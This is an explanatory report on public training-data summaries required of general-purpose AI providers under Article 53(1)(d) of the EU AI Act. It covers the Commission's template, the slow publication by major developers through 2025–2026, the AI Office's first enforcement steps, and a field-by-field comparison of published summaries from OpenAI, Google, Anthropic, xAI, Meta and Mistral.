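# Public Summaries of AI Training Data under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, 2025–2026

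## What must a training-data summary contain, and by when?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A company or body that places such a model on the EU market is called its provider. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish a summary of the content used to train each new model. They must use a template that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025 with an explanatory notice.

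Until then, disclosure was voluntary and declining. OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not that of its successor, GPT-4, as the think tank Open Future noted in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024).

### Who owes a summary, and who can use it

Article 53(1) of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities (point a), inform the companies that build on their model (point b), adopt a policy for complying with copyright law (point c) and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" (point d). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, supplies the template for the summary. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public are exempt from points (a) and (b), unless the model is among the most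 advanced ones that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Point (d) applies to every provider, including those that give their models away. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the Commission's *Article 53*, includes that year's amendments, which left point (d) unchanged.

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much computation corresponds to a model of about a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. A provider based in any country is covered if it offers the model to Europeans through a download, a cloud service or an app.

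The European Parliament proposed the clause as a copyright measure after organisations of authors and other rightsholders raised concerns about models trained on creative work, according to Warso, Gahntz and Keller in *Sufficiently detailed* (2024), a policy brief from Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation. EU copyright law allows text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works, if the copier had lawful access and the rightsholder has not made a rights reservation, which is a machine-readable refusal. Authors cannot check either condition without some idea of what a provider collected.

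Other people also have an interest in knowing what data a model was trained on. Someone whose personal data a provider has used can ask to see it, or to have it corrected or deleted, under data protection law, but must first suspect that the provider has it. Researchers who study bias or error in a model need to know what it learned from. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) recognises these interests, as well as those of companies that integrate a model into their own products, consumers, and competitors who want to know whether a rival trained on their models' outputs.

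### The compromise over trade secrets

The Act's only guidance on how much detail is "sufficient" is in Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take due account of trade secrets. A provider should list the main collections of data, such as large databases or archives, and describe the rest in a narrative.

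Both sides found support in that wording. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that providers' secrets needed safeguarding "at all costs". Open Future replied that EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Pages scraped from the open web are hardly secret, and even for secret data, a summary does not let a competitor rebuild the dataset. This reply is strong on public sources but weaker on the proportions in which a provider mixes them, which a competitor could well use.

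In a January 2025 presentation, *Template for summary of training data*, the European AI Office described its approach as disclosing "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". The finished template applies this by requiring providers to give the most detail about public datasets and their own web crawling, and the least about data they have licensed.

### General information

The provider uses the first of the template's three parts to identify itself, its EU representative if it is based outside the EU, the exact version or versions of the model, and the date each came onto the EU market. If the model is a modified version of another, the provider also names the original and links to its summary.

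The next part of the template covers the kinds of data, called modalities. For each modality, the provider describes the content in general terms (fiction, press publications, source code, podcasts) and ticks one of three size bands, based on the estimated total across all sources after cleaning and filtering.

| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
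| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The middle band for text is so wide that it includes both a model trained on 2 billion tokens and one trained on 9 trillion. A provider may instead give the approximate size of its text data in another unit.

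This part ends with the month the provider last acquired training data, whether training continues on newer data, and the languages covered, especially the official EU languages. It also includes regional or demographic features if the provider has that information readily available.

### Sources of data

The second part covers the data used at every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, and groups it by source.

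*Public datasets* are collections compiled by third parties that anyone can download for free. The provider must name and link to each large dataset, but need only describe smaller ones in general terms. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of any one kind, such as text or images, used in training.

*Private datasets* fall into two groups. For data licensed commercially from rightsholders or their representatives, the provider answers yes or no to whether it has such licences and ticks the kinds of data covered. It need not name the licensor, on the reasoning that the rightsholders are parties to the contract and already know about it. For private data from anyone else, such as a data broker, the provider names the main datasets if their use is publicly known and otherwise describes them in general terms.

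*Crawled data* is data that the provider's own crawlers collected. Crawlers are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content. This is the most demanding part of the form. The provider names its crawlers, explains their purpose and describes how they handle paywalls, password-protected sites and robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may visit. The provider also gives the months when collection began and ended, the types of site visited and a list of web domains.

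Under *User data*, the provider states, yes or no, whether it trained on people's conversations with its models and whether it trained on data from its other products, such as an email service or a social network. If so, it describes the products. Data that a business customer supplies to adapt a model for its own purposes does not count as user data.

*Synthetic data* is material that another AI model generated for the training. The provider must name that model if it is on the market. If it is not, such as when the provider keeps it for internal use, the provider must still give some information about it, so that nobody can hide a source by passing it through an unreleased model. Using AI only to clean or label existing data does not count as synthetic data. The last heading, *other sources*, covers books the provider digitised itself and examples or ratings written by paid workers.

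### The list of domains

Providers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled and used, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

If a crawl covered 1,000,000 domains, a large provider would list the top 100,000 by volume. A small provider would list only 1,000, because 5% would be 50,000, which is above the cap. The 5% figure determines the length of a small provider's list only when its crawl covers fewer than 20,000 domains; for a crawl of 10,000, it would list 500. A regional newspaper ranked 150,000th in the larger crawl would appear on neither list, even if the crawler had copied its whole archive. Since the list gives only names of the form "example.com", a writer whose blog is on a large hosting platform would see only the platform's name.

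The rule does not specify whether "size" means file size, token count or something else, as the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The choice matters when a crawl mixes kinds of data. If 950,000 of a million domains supplied text and 50,000 supplied video, taking the top 10% of each group would yield 95,000 text domains and 5,000 video domains. A single ranking by file size might instead put all 50,000 video domains on top, leaving room for only 50,000 text domains. The template calls for a list that is "representative" across kinds of data but does not explain how to make one.

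A second gap is that the list covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset. A provider that trained on its snapshots names Common Crawl but does not have to list the sites in them, which may number in the millions.

Providers do not have to list individual works or web addresses, which the European Commission reasoned would go beyond a "summary". Under Recital 108, the AI Office monitors whether providers meet the duty without checking each work for copyright compliance. Providers may also withhold the exact mix of sources and leave out documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them. For domains below the cut-off, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a given site.

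### Rights reservations and illegal content

In the template's third part, the provider states whether it has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that includes respect for rights reservations. It also describes what it did to honour such reservations before and during collection, including which opt-out signals it recognises and, where relevant, what the compilers of third-party datasets did. Under a second heading, it describes in general terms how it kept illegal content out of the training data: child sexual abuse material, terrorist content, and works used without permission. The Commission lists blacklists, keywords and automatic classifiers as example methods. The provider need not describe filtering meant to make the model more capable.

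### How the Commission arrived at this form

Open Future and Mozilla drafted a template before the AI Office did. They attached the first version to their June 2024 brief and published a revision that September as *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024). In summer 2024, the AI Office ran a public consultation on general-purpose models, which drew more than 430 responses. In January 2025 it presented its own outline to the people drafting the Code of Practice. It then took written comments and, by its own count, considered the views of 111 stakeholders: providers, business associations, rightsholders, academics, civil society groups and public authorities. The AI Office had planned to finish the template by June, but published it nine days before the duty took effect.

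| | Blueprint, September 2024 | AI Office outline, January 2025 | Template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size | Exact totals in works, tokens and gigabytes | Number of tokens or bytes, images, minutes | Three size bands |
| Datasets | All, each with its size and share of the total | Public and unlicensed private sets above 5% of their category | Public sets above 3% for a kind of data; unlicensed private sets if publicly known |
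| Licensed data | Source and licence, including exclusivity | Size for each kind of data | Yes or no, and kinds of data |
| Crawled domains | Top 5% or 100,000 for each kind of data | Top 10% for each kind of data | Top 10%, "representative" across kinds |

In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso listed three things the Commission took from the blueprint: the range of legitimate interests, the coverage of all training stages, and the categories of sources. The two documents do sort sources in much the same way. But the Commission dropped nearly every exact quantity, which Warso blamed on industry lobbying.

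The final template tightened some rules and loosened others. In Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), Warso and Gahntz objected that a provider could get under the 5% threshold by splitting Common Crawl by language or country. The final template lowers the threshold to 3%, applies it to each kind of data separately and forbids such splitting. The January outline also denied small providers the shorter domain list if their model posed systemic risk, but the template has no such exception.

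### Deadlines, updates and modified models

A provider releasing a new model on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 must publish the summary by the day of release, both on its official website and alongside the model wherever it is distributed. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 under Article 111(3) of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after that date, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

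Records of old training runs may no longer exist, so the provider of a model from before August 2025 may omit information that it cannot recover despite its best efforts, or could recover only with disproportionate effort. It must disclose the gap in the summary and justify it. Providers of newer models have no such general allowance, though a few fields require only information that is known or practicable to obtain.

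A provider that keeps training its model on additional data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary's content in a "materially significant" way. WilmerHale noted that the Commission has not defined how much additional training triggers this requirement.

A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. A company that exceeds the threshold needs to summarise only the data it added and name the model it started from.

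The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's digest, explains that under the Commission's guidelines, anything that developer builds on the same large pre-training run, the costly first stage of training, remains the same model. This lends some support to Open Future's concern, raised in July 2025, that providers would present a version "4.5" or "3.1" as an update to prolong the grace period. On this reading, a version released in 2026 could go without a summary until August 2027 if it was built on a pre-training run already on the market before August 2025. A version built on a new run needs a summary on the day of release, but outsiders often cannot tell which kind of run was used.

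## Who published summaries, and what did the AI Office do about the rest?

For seven months after the duty took effect in August 2025, outside researchers found no summary from any of the best-known developers. Small projects, most of them open-source, published first. The large companies followed between March and August 2026, as the date approached when the AI Office could start fining them.

### A few sentences in place of a summary

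OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish a summary began. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and the French company Mistral released its 3-series at the start of December. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (Warso and Keller, Open Future, 2025) reprints the passages on training data from these models' documentation, which total about 200 words. OpenAI wrote only one sentence, saying that its data came from the public internet, partner companies, users, human trainers and researchers. Mistral also said it had trained on users' inputs to its products and the products' outputs. Google named no dataset, crawler or domain and gave no sizes, but it listed six kinds of source that match the template's headings almost one for one, so it probably wrote the list with the template in mind.

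All three companies had signed the Code of Practice. Warso and Keller suggested two reasons for the delay. Each developer may have been waiting for another to go first, since nobody risked a fine before August 2026, or developers may not have wanted to show that they all train on much the same scraped web data. The timing of what followed fits the first explanation but can't be used to test the second.

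A more systematic search came in January 2026. Two researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin and a colleague from Mozilla used search engines and AI search tools, then went by hand through model repositories, legal pages and technical reports. As Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, recount, they began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found nothing from any of them. By 20 January they had four summaries:

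- SmolLM3-3B, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face
- the Apertus models, from the Swiss AI Initiative
- Bielik v3, from the Polish project SpeakLeash
- Bria 3.2, from Bria AI, which trains on licensed data only

They also assessed a fifth document, a "data summary card" that Microsoft had posted alongside its Phi-4 model. Its layout resembled the template, but Microsoft had not labelled it as the summary the Act requires.

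Blankvoort and colleagues report that when the news outlet Euractiv asked the large developers about this in January, Google and OpenAI said they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* describes the Commission as willing to impose fines but still assessing whether the newer models were immediately subject to the duty.

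On 4 March the same three researchers reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the leading developers had still published nothing. They argued that if small teams could fill in the form, well-funded companies could too. This is a good answer to the general objection that the form is too much work, but it is less convincing for companies that crawl the web themselves. Apertus and SmolLM3 used data that others had collected, and Bria used licensed data, so none of the three had to compile a list of crawled domains, the most demanding part of the form.

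### The summaries arrive

In the summer of 2026, before enforcement began, the independent blogger Maynard compiled a dataset of summaries covering 11 models from seven providers, described in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. It included Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's for Muse Spark and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI.

OpenAI must have first published its GPT-5.5 summary between early March and July 2026. The March search found nothing from OpenAI, and Maynard's dataset, *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, had an entry for the summary in July, before the document's "last updated" date of 29 July. The document is still labelled "v1", so OpenAI changed the file without giving it a new version number.

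At the end of July, OpenAI wrote on its help page *EU AI Act* that it publishes summaries "in accordance with our obligations under Article 53(1)(d)". In January, the company had still been working out what those obligations were. The page still contained the drafting note "link to updated blog post", so it seems to have been published in some haste.

Maynard's main explanation for the remaining absences was the transition period for older models, which runs until August 2027, but this does not fit Mistral or Anthropic very well. Mistral released its 3-series four months after the duty began, and Maynard's post names Fable 5 as Anthropic's current flagship. Both companies published summaries soon after the post, without waiting for 2027.

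On 7 August 2026, five days into enforcement, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) published its first full count, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It covers documents from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as well as from the companies on Maynard's list. Some of the rise from 11 to 39 may come from summaries that Maynard missed rather than from new publication. No official registry of summaries exists, and AIAL found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, after much searching by hand.

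By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries found and 46 models with a summary missing. Both figures had roughly doubled since August. Found summaries made up 63% of the entries, compared with 66% in August, so publication had kept pace with new releases but had not closed the gap.

| Provider | Summaries found | Models listed as missing one |
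|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 |
| ByteDance | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 |
| Black Forest Labs | 1 | 4 |
| IBM | 0 | 4 |

Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries found, including ones for Phi-1 and Phi-2, small models from 2023 that don't need a summary until August 2027. The total therefore doesn't measure how many required summaries were published on time.

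The six Anthropic models without summaries are all older ones, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Every later Claude model on the list has a summary, so Anthropic apparently started with Opus 4.7 and did not add summaries for earlier models. Google and Mistral did so for at least some of theirs, including Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, which were released in 2025 with only a paragraph each on training data. GPT-5, the first of the models that Open Future complained about, is on neither list.

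In August, AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei as companies that had recently released models without one, and it drew the AI Office's attention to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which press reports had compared with the larger American models. By December, Tencent had a summary for its Hy3 model, DeepSeek had one for DeepSeek-V4, and ByteDance had four. AIAL lists no models from Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi, Huawei or Moonshot among either the summaries it found or the 46 it counted as missing, so the count of 46 may be too low as well as too high.

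### Which models need a summary of their own?

AIAL calls its list of missing summaries a preliminary analysis. Only the Commission, and then the EU's courts, can decide that a provider has broken the rule. Several entries could be mistaken, because a provider may have to publish only one summary for several products.

Versions that a developer builds on one pre-training run count as the same model, and the template has space for several versions in one document. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary states that it covers four Apertus models, with two versions at each of two sizes. AIAL gave this summary the highest marks of the first five it assessed, so AIAL's objection is not to shared documents as such.

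OpenAI published a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6, but AIAL lists summaries for two other versions, Sol and Terra, as missing. AIAL concedes that if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI would in theory not need to publish another summary for Sol, unless the two differ enough to count as separate models. It still proposes treating them as separate, arguing that both pose systemic risk.

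That last step is weak because systemic risk brings extra safety duties under the Act but does not determine whether two products are one model or two. The better test is whether Luna and Sol came from the same pre-training run, which only OpenAI knows. OpenAI could end the dispute by adding a line to the Luna summary that names the versions the summary covers.

AIAL reports that Google publishes single summaries for broad groups of models, such as the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family". Models within a group can differ considerably in how Google trained them, so a reader cannot tell which data went into which model. AIAL contrasts this with Anthropic and Mistral, which publish separate summaries for models in the same family. Those summaries often show real differences, including in the date each model came onto the market.

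The effect on the count is large, because 14 of the 46 missing summaries are Google's. Google might say its family documents already cover seven of these models: four Gemini Flash models, two Flash Lite models and DiffusionGemma. That would be harder to argue for Veo 3.1, which generates video, or for the Gemini Robotics models. If the Commission accepted wide family documents, Google's shortfall could fall by half. Otherwise, Google would have the largest backlog of any provider on the list.

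AIAL says it leaves out models whose deadline is 2027, yet its other entries include Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Google released Gemini 2.5 before August 2025. If the later versions build on the same pre-training runs, the 2027 deadline applies to them too. AIAL has evidently decided that it doesn't, but it would need the providers' training records to be sure.

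### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to obtain those records. Under Article 91 of the Act it can demand documents and information from a provider, including training-data summaries, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*, which digests a legal analysis by Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or commission independent experts to do so. Under Article 93 it can request corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market. Article 91 matters most for summaries, since testing a finished model reveals little about which datasets were used to train it.

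Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined for refusing a request for information, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A provider therefore cannot withhold its training records and wait for the Office to prove that its summary is inadequate.

The AI Office prefers to assess compliance through "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only when a dialogue does not resolve the case, according to its FAQ, quoted in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It had spent the preceding year on such contacts. Mätzler, whose firm represents non-European providers in the EU, calls the Office's approach in that period very cooperative.

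The AI Office also met the signatories of the Code. *Dispatch from Brussels*, a bulletin of the British trade association techUK, reports that on 17 July 2026 they discussed a commitment to publish enough information for rightsholders to identify the signatories' crawlers and see how those crawlers read robots.txt (Maiziere, 2026).

People outside the AI Office can bring cases to its notice, some more easily than others. According to WilmerHale, the Office can act on complaints and on "qualified alerts" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels that the Office opened when enforcement began. Anyone may complain about the providers of AI systems that the Office supervises. People who work with a provider can report violations in confidence,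 and companies that build on a general-purpose model can report the model's provider. A novelist who cannot find a model's summary does not obviously qualify for any of the three, because her complaint concerns a model rather than a system, and she neither works with the provider nor builds on the model.

### The first formal requests

The Office used its new powers for the first time on 24 August 2026, when it sent providers a document headed "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, the Office's questions were based on the assumption that providers had used the preceding year to work out whether the Act covered their models, draft their documentation and appoint a representative in the EU. Providers whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions.

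Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview, which Euractiv published two days later. Some concerned security. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Office also raised security with OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents with their AI agents. Other requests, sent to more than 30 AI companies, concerned how they comply with EU copyright law. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the training-data form or answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

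Virkkunen did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. AIAL's list that month had only 20 models, and the Office wrote to more than 30 companies, so the recipients must include some that AIAL had not listed. Either the Office knew of missing summaries that AIAL had not counted, or it also wrote to companies that had published a summary but ignored the Office's informal questions. Virkkunen's description allows for both.

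Virkkunen's reported remarks deal with missing forms and unanswered questions, and they give no standard for how detailed a summary must be. A company that published a thin summary and replied to informal questions would not fall into either of her two groups. Euractiv had raised the quality of summaries on 7 August, under the headline "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures", and its later article repeats that many developers had provided only cursory information or none.

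If a company leaves a request unanswered, the Commission can send a second one and can fine the company only if that also goes unanswered, Euractiv explains. A fine for the summary itself would be a separate, later step.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any such fine. It had not published any finding that a provider's summary was missing or inadequate, or any new guidance on when a model needs its own summary. AIAL's page still described the Office as investigating. The explanatory notice had allowed for a review of the template before enforcement began, but providers were still using the July 2025 version.

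## What do the published summaries disclose?

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and follows the Commission's template heading by heading. OpenAI finished it on 2 September 2026, the day before releasing the model in the EU. The company left hardly any field blank, but often wrote a general description where it was supposed to give a name.

### GPT-6 Astra, field by field

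OpenAI selected the highest size band for all four kinds of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. It used some of this audio and video only as transcripts or captions. The newest data dates from 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release.

OpenAI's list of large public datasets is one sentence: "The training data for GPT-6 Astra includes text from Common Crawl." OpenAI doesn't say which of Common Crawl's many snapshots it used. It also ticked images, audio and video as types of public data it used, but named no dataset for any of them. Given the 3% threshold for naming a dataset, the list would be complete only if OpenAI's public images, audio and video each came from at least 34 datasets. That is possible, but the list is more likely incomplete.

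For licensed data, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", to the template's "Yes" and "No", and ticked it. It explained that its "broad partnerships" may include the right to display a partner's content in its products, access to non-public archives and metadata, or both. It then ticked text, images, audio and video as the kinds of data covered, which makes sense only if some of these partnerships supplied training data. OpenAI also obtained private datasets from other third parties, and describes their content only as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

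OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and says it designed GPTBot to obey robots.txt and not to get around paywalls, captchas or passwords. Where the list of crawled domains should be, OpenAI names no domains and describes only types of site, including "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals". A website owner can learn how to keep GPTBot out in future, but not whether it has already copied the site.

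In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, and "Yes" when asked about its other products, which it says include ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. It probably took "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no public users before its release, and counted conversations with earlier models as data from another product. Someone who read only the "No" could wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not train on conversations.

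For synthetic data, OpenAI names three of its own models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It says it also used "specialized internal and third-party models", but doesn't name them. A competitor therefore can't tell from this whether OpenAI trained on its model's outputs. Under other sources, OpenAI says that it and its vendors created data, partly with experienced professionals who produced examples of office work.

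OpenAI says it obeys robots.txt when it crawls and also checks the sites in public datasets for GPTBot opt-outs "where those signals are available". It uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal" when deciding which sites to exclude. Its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. This wording does not confirm that OpenAI has used any of these methods.

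### What changed from one OpenAI model to the next

Very little did. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) have the same single dataset, the same crawler and the same sentence about crawled domains as the one for GPT-6 Astra. Apart from the models' names, these are the substantive differences:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
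|---|---|---|---|
| Release in the EU | 11 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Newest data | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Crawling period (approximate) | 2018 to August 2025 | 2018 to December 2025 | March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| OpenAI models named as sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

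OpenAI's video data grew past a million hours between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which came out just over four months apart. The newest data for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is two or three months more recent than the last crawled page, so it must have come from another source, such as users, partners or other AI models.

The new summary gives March 2013 as the start date for crawling, but OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so its own crawler cannot have collected anything that early. OpenAI may have counted older pages that somebody else gathered, but it does not explain the date or why the two earlier summaries give 2018.

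OpenAI states in all three documents that the model is not a modification of an earlier one and that the information also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". It doesn't name those releases, so it is unclear whether the GPT-5.5 document covers GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, which the AI Accountability Lab lists as lacking a summary.

### The same questions, answered by other companies

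Five other large developers and one fully open project filled in the same form:

- Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), updated on 2 July, covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.
- Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5 and has the same date as the model's release, 23 July.
- xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) appeared in July. The company, by then called SpacexAI, revised it on 12 August to add Grok 4.6, in SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).
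- Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Muse Spark. Meta wrote its date as "7/8/26", which AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) records as 8 July.
- Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Ministral 3 3B, a small model with three billion parameters.
- The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, whose developers aim to make all its training data public.

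| Model | Public datasets named | Crawler named | Crawling period | Domains listed | Models named as sources of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl, no version | GPTBot | March 2013 to May 2026 | No, types only | GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | By link only | "Knowledge cut-off" of January 2025 | No, types only | "Gemini 3 family" |
| Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl, no version | ClaudeBot | March 2024 to July 2026 | No, types only | None |
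| Grok 4.5 (August version) | None | "xAI Web Crawler" | January 2024 to June 2026 | Only X, otherwise types | Grok 4.3 |
| Muse Spark | None | By link only | Up to June 2026 | No, link only | None |
| Ministral 3 3B | Common Crawl, no version | "NA" | Up to July 2025 | No, types only | Mistral Small 3.1, Medium 3 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 18 | No | Not given | No | None |

**Datasets.** Common Crawl is the only public dataset that any of the six companies names, and none gives a version. Anthropic also says it used specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, but doesn't say which. In this field, Meta describes its overall data mix, including public posts from Facebook and Instagram, which are user data rather than a public dataset. Google says its datasets span "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026) points out that Google used the same sentence in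 its summary for another model.

**Domains.** X is the only website that any of the six names in this field. SpacexAI, which owns X, added it in August. Anthropic mentions "math sites" and top-level domains "such as .com, .org, and .net", a description that excludes almost no websites. Meta refers readers to a page about its crawlers, the same page it gives instead of the crawlers' names.

The descriptions of site types are also too similar to distinguish one company's data from another's. xAI and OpenAI both end their descriptions with "region-specific portals", and both describe the languages in their data as "Multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". Either one company copied the other or both worked from a common draft.

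**Crawlers.** A website owner needs to know a crawler's name to write a rule for it in robots.txt. Mistral AI ticked "Yes" for crawlers and says that they respect robots.txt, but entered "NA" for their names. xAI gives the name "xAI Web Crawler", which seems more like a description than an identifier. Google links to a list of its crawlers and gives their purposes as building its search indexes, "other product specific crawls" and analysis. It does not list AI training as a purpose, although the question is about crawlers that collected training data.

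**Dates.** Anthropic and xAI give the months when crawling began and ended, as they should. Google gives a knowledge cut-off, the date up to which a model is supposed to know about the world, for both the crawling period and the newest data. That date cannot be right for the whole model family, because Google says it generated synthetic data with "externally available" Gemini 3 models, and the earliest of those came out in November 2025, ten months after the cut-off.

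Mistral dated its document 31 July 2025 but gave the model's release date as 2 December 2025. The company either knew the release date four months ahead or edited the file later without changing the date at the top.

**User data.** The companies disclose most in this category, at least about which products they draw on. Meta uses data from Facebook and Instagram, and Google uses chats with its Gemini apps. Anthropic says it may use conversations and coding sessions if a user sends feedback or otherwise allows it, as well as data derived from its own employees' use of unreleased models. SpacexAI trained Grok 4.6 partly on anonymised "workflow data" from Cursor, an AI code editor. Mistral and OpenAI answered "No" about interactions with the model and "Yes" about other products, while Anthropic, xAI and Meta answered "Yes" to both. Given how OpenAI seems to have read the question, the different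 answers may not reflect different practices.

**Licensed and other data.** Anthropic, xAI and Meta answered "Yes" to having commercial licences. Mistral and OpenAI ticked "Other", though Mistral's explanation, that it "concludes data access agreements with rights holders", amounts to a yes. Under other sources, Anthropic reports that part of its data comes from "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books that it bought and scanned. It gives no titles, publishers or quantities.

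The template requires providers to name any model on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data. Anthropic and Meta name none. Anthropic lists only the types of model it used (speech-to-text, language and vision-language models), and Meta refers to "a collection of generative AI models". Mistral AI names two of its own models but says it also obtained synthetic data from outside suppliers, whose models it does not identify.

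**Rights reservations and illegal content.** Publishers can use Google-Extended, a control separate from the one for search, to keep their pages out of training for the Gemini models behind Google's Gemini apps and business platform. xAI's only example of an opt-out in July was that it does not train on posts by X users who have refused. Meta did not describe any measures, but repeated that it publishes information about its crawlers elsewhere. Both xAI and Meta state that they have not signed the Code's copyright commitments.

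On illegal content, Google mentions filtering for child sexual abuse material, pornography and violence, but no measures against pirated works. Anthropic lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" without saying what kinds of content it looks for.

One of these documents, SpacexAI's, improved when it was revised in August. The revision named X, Grok 4.3 and Cursor, and added the US piracy list that OpenAI also uses. It also described the company's private datasets in more detail, mentioning licensed images and material from individual creators, but still named no public dataset.

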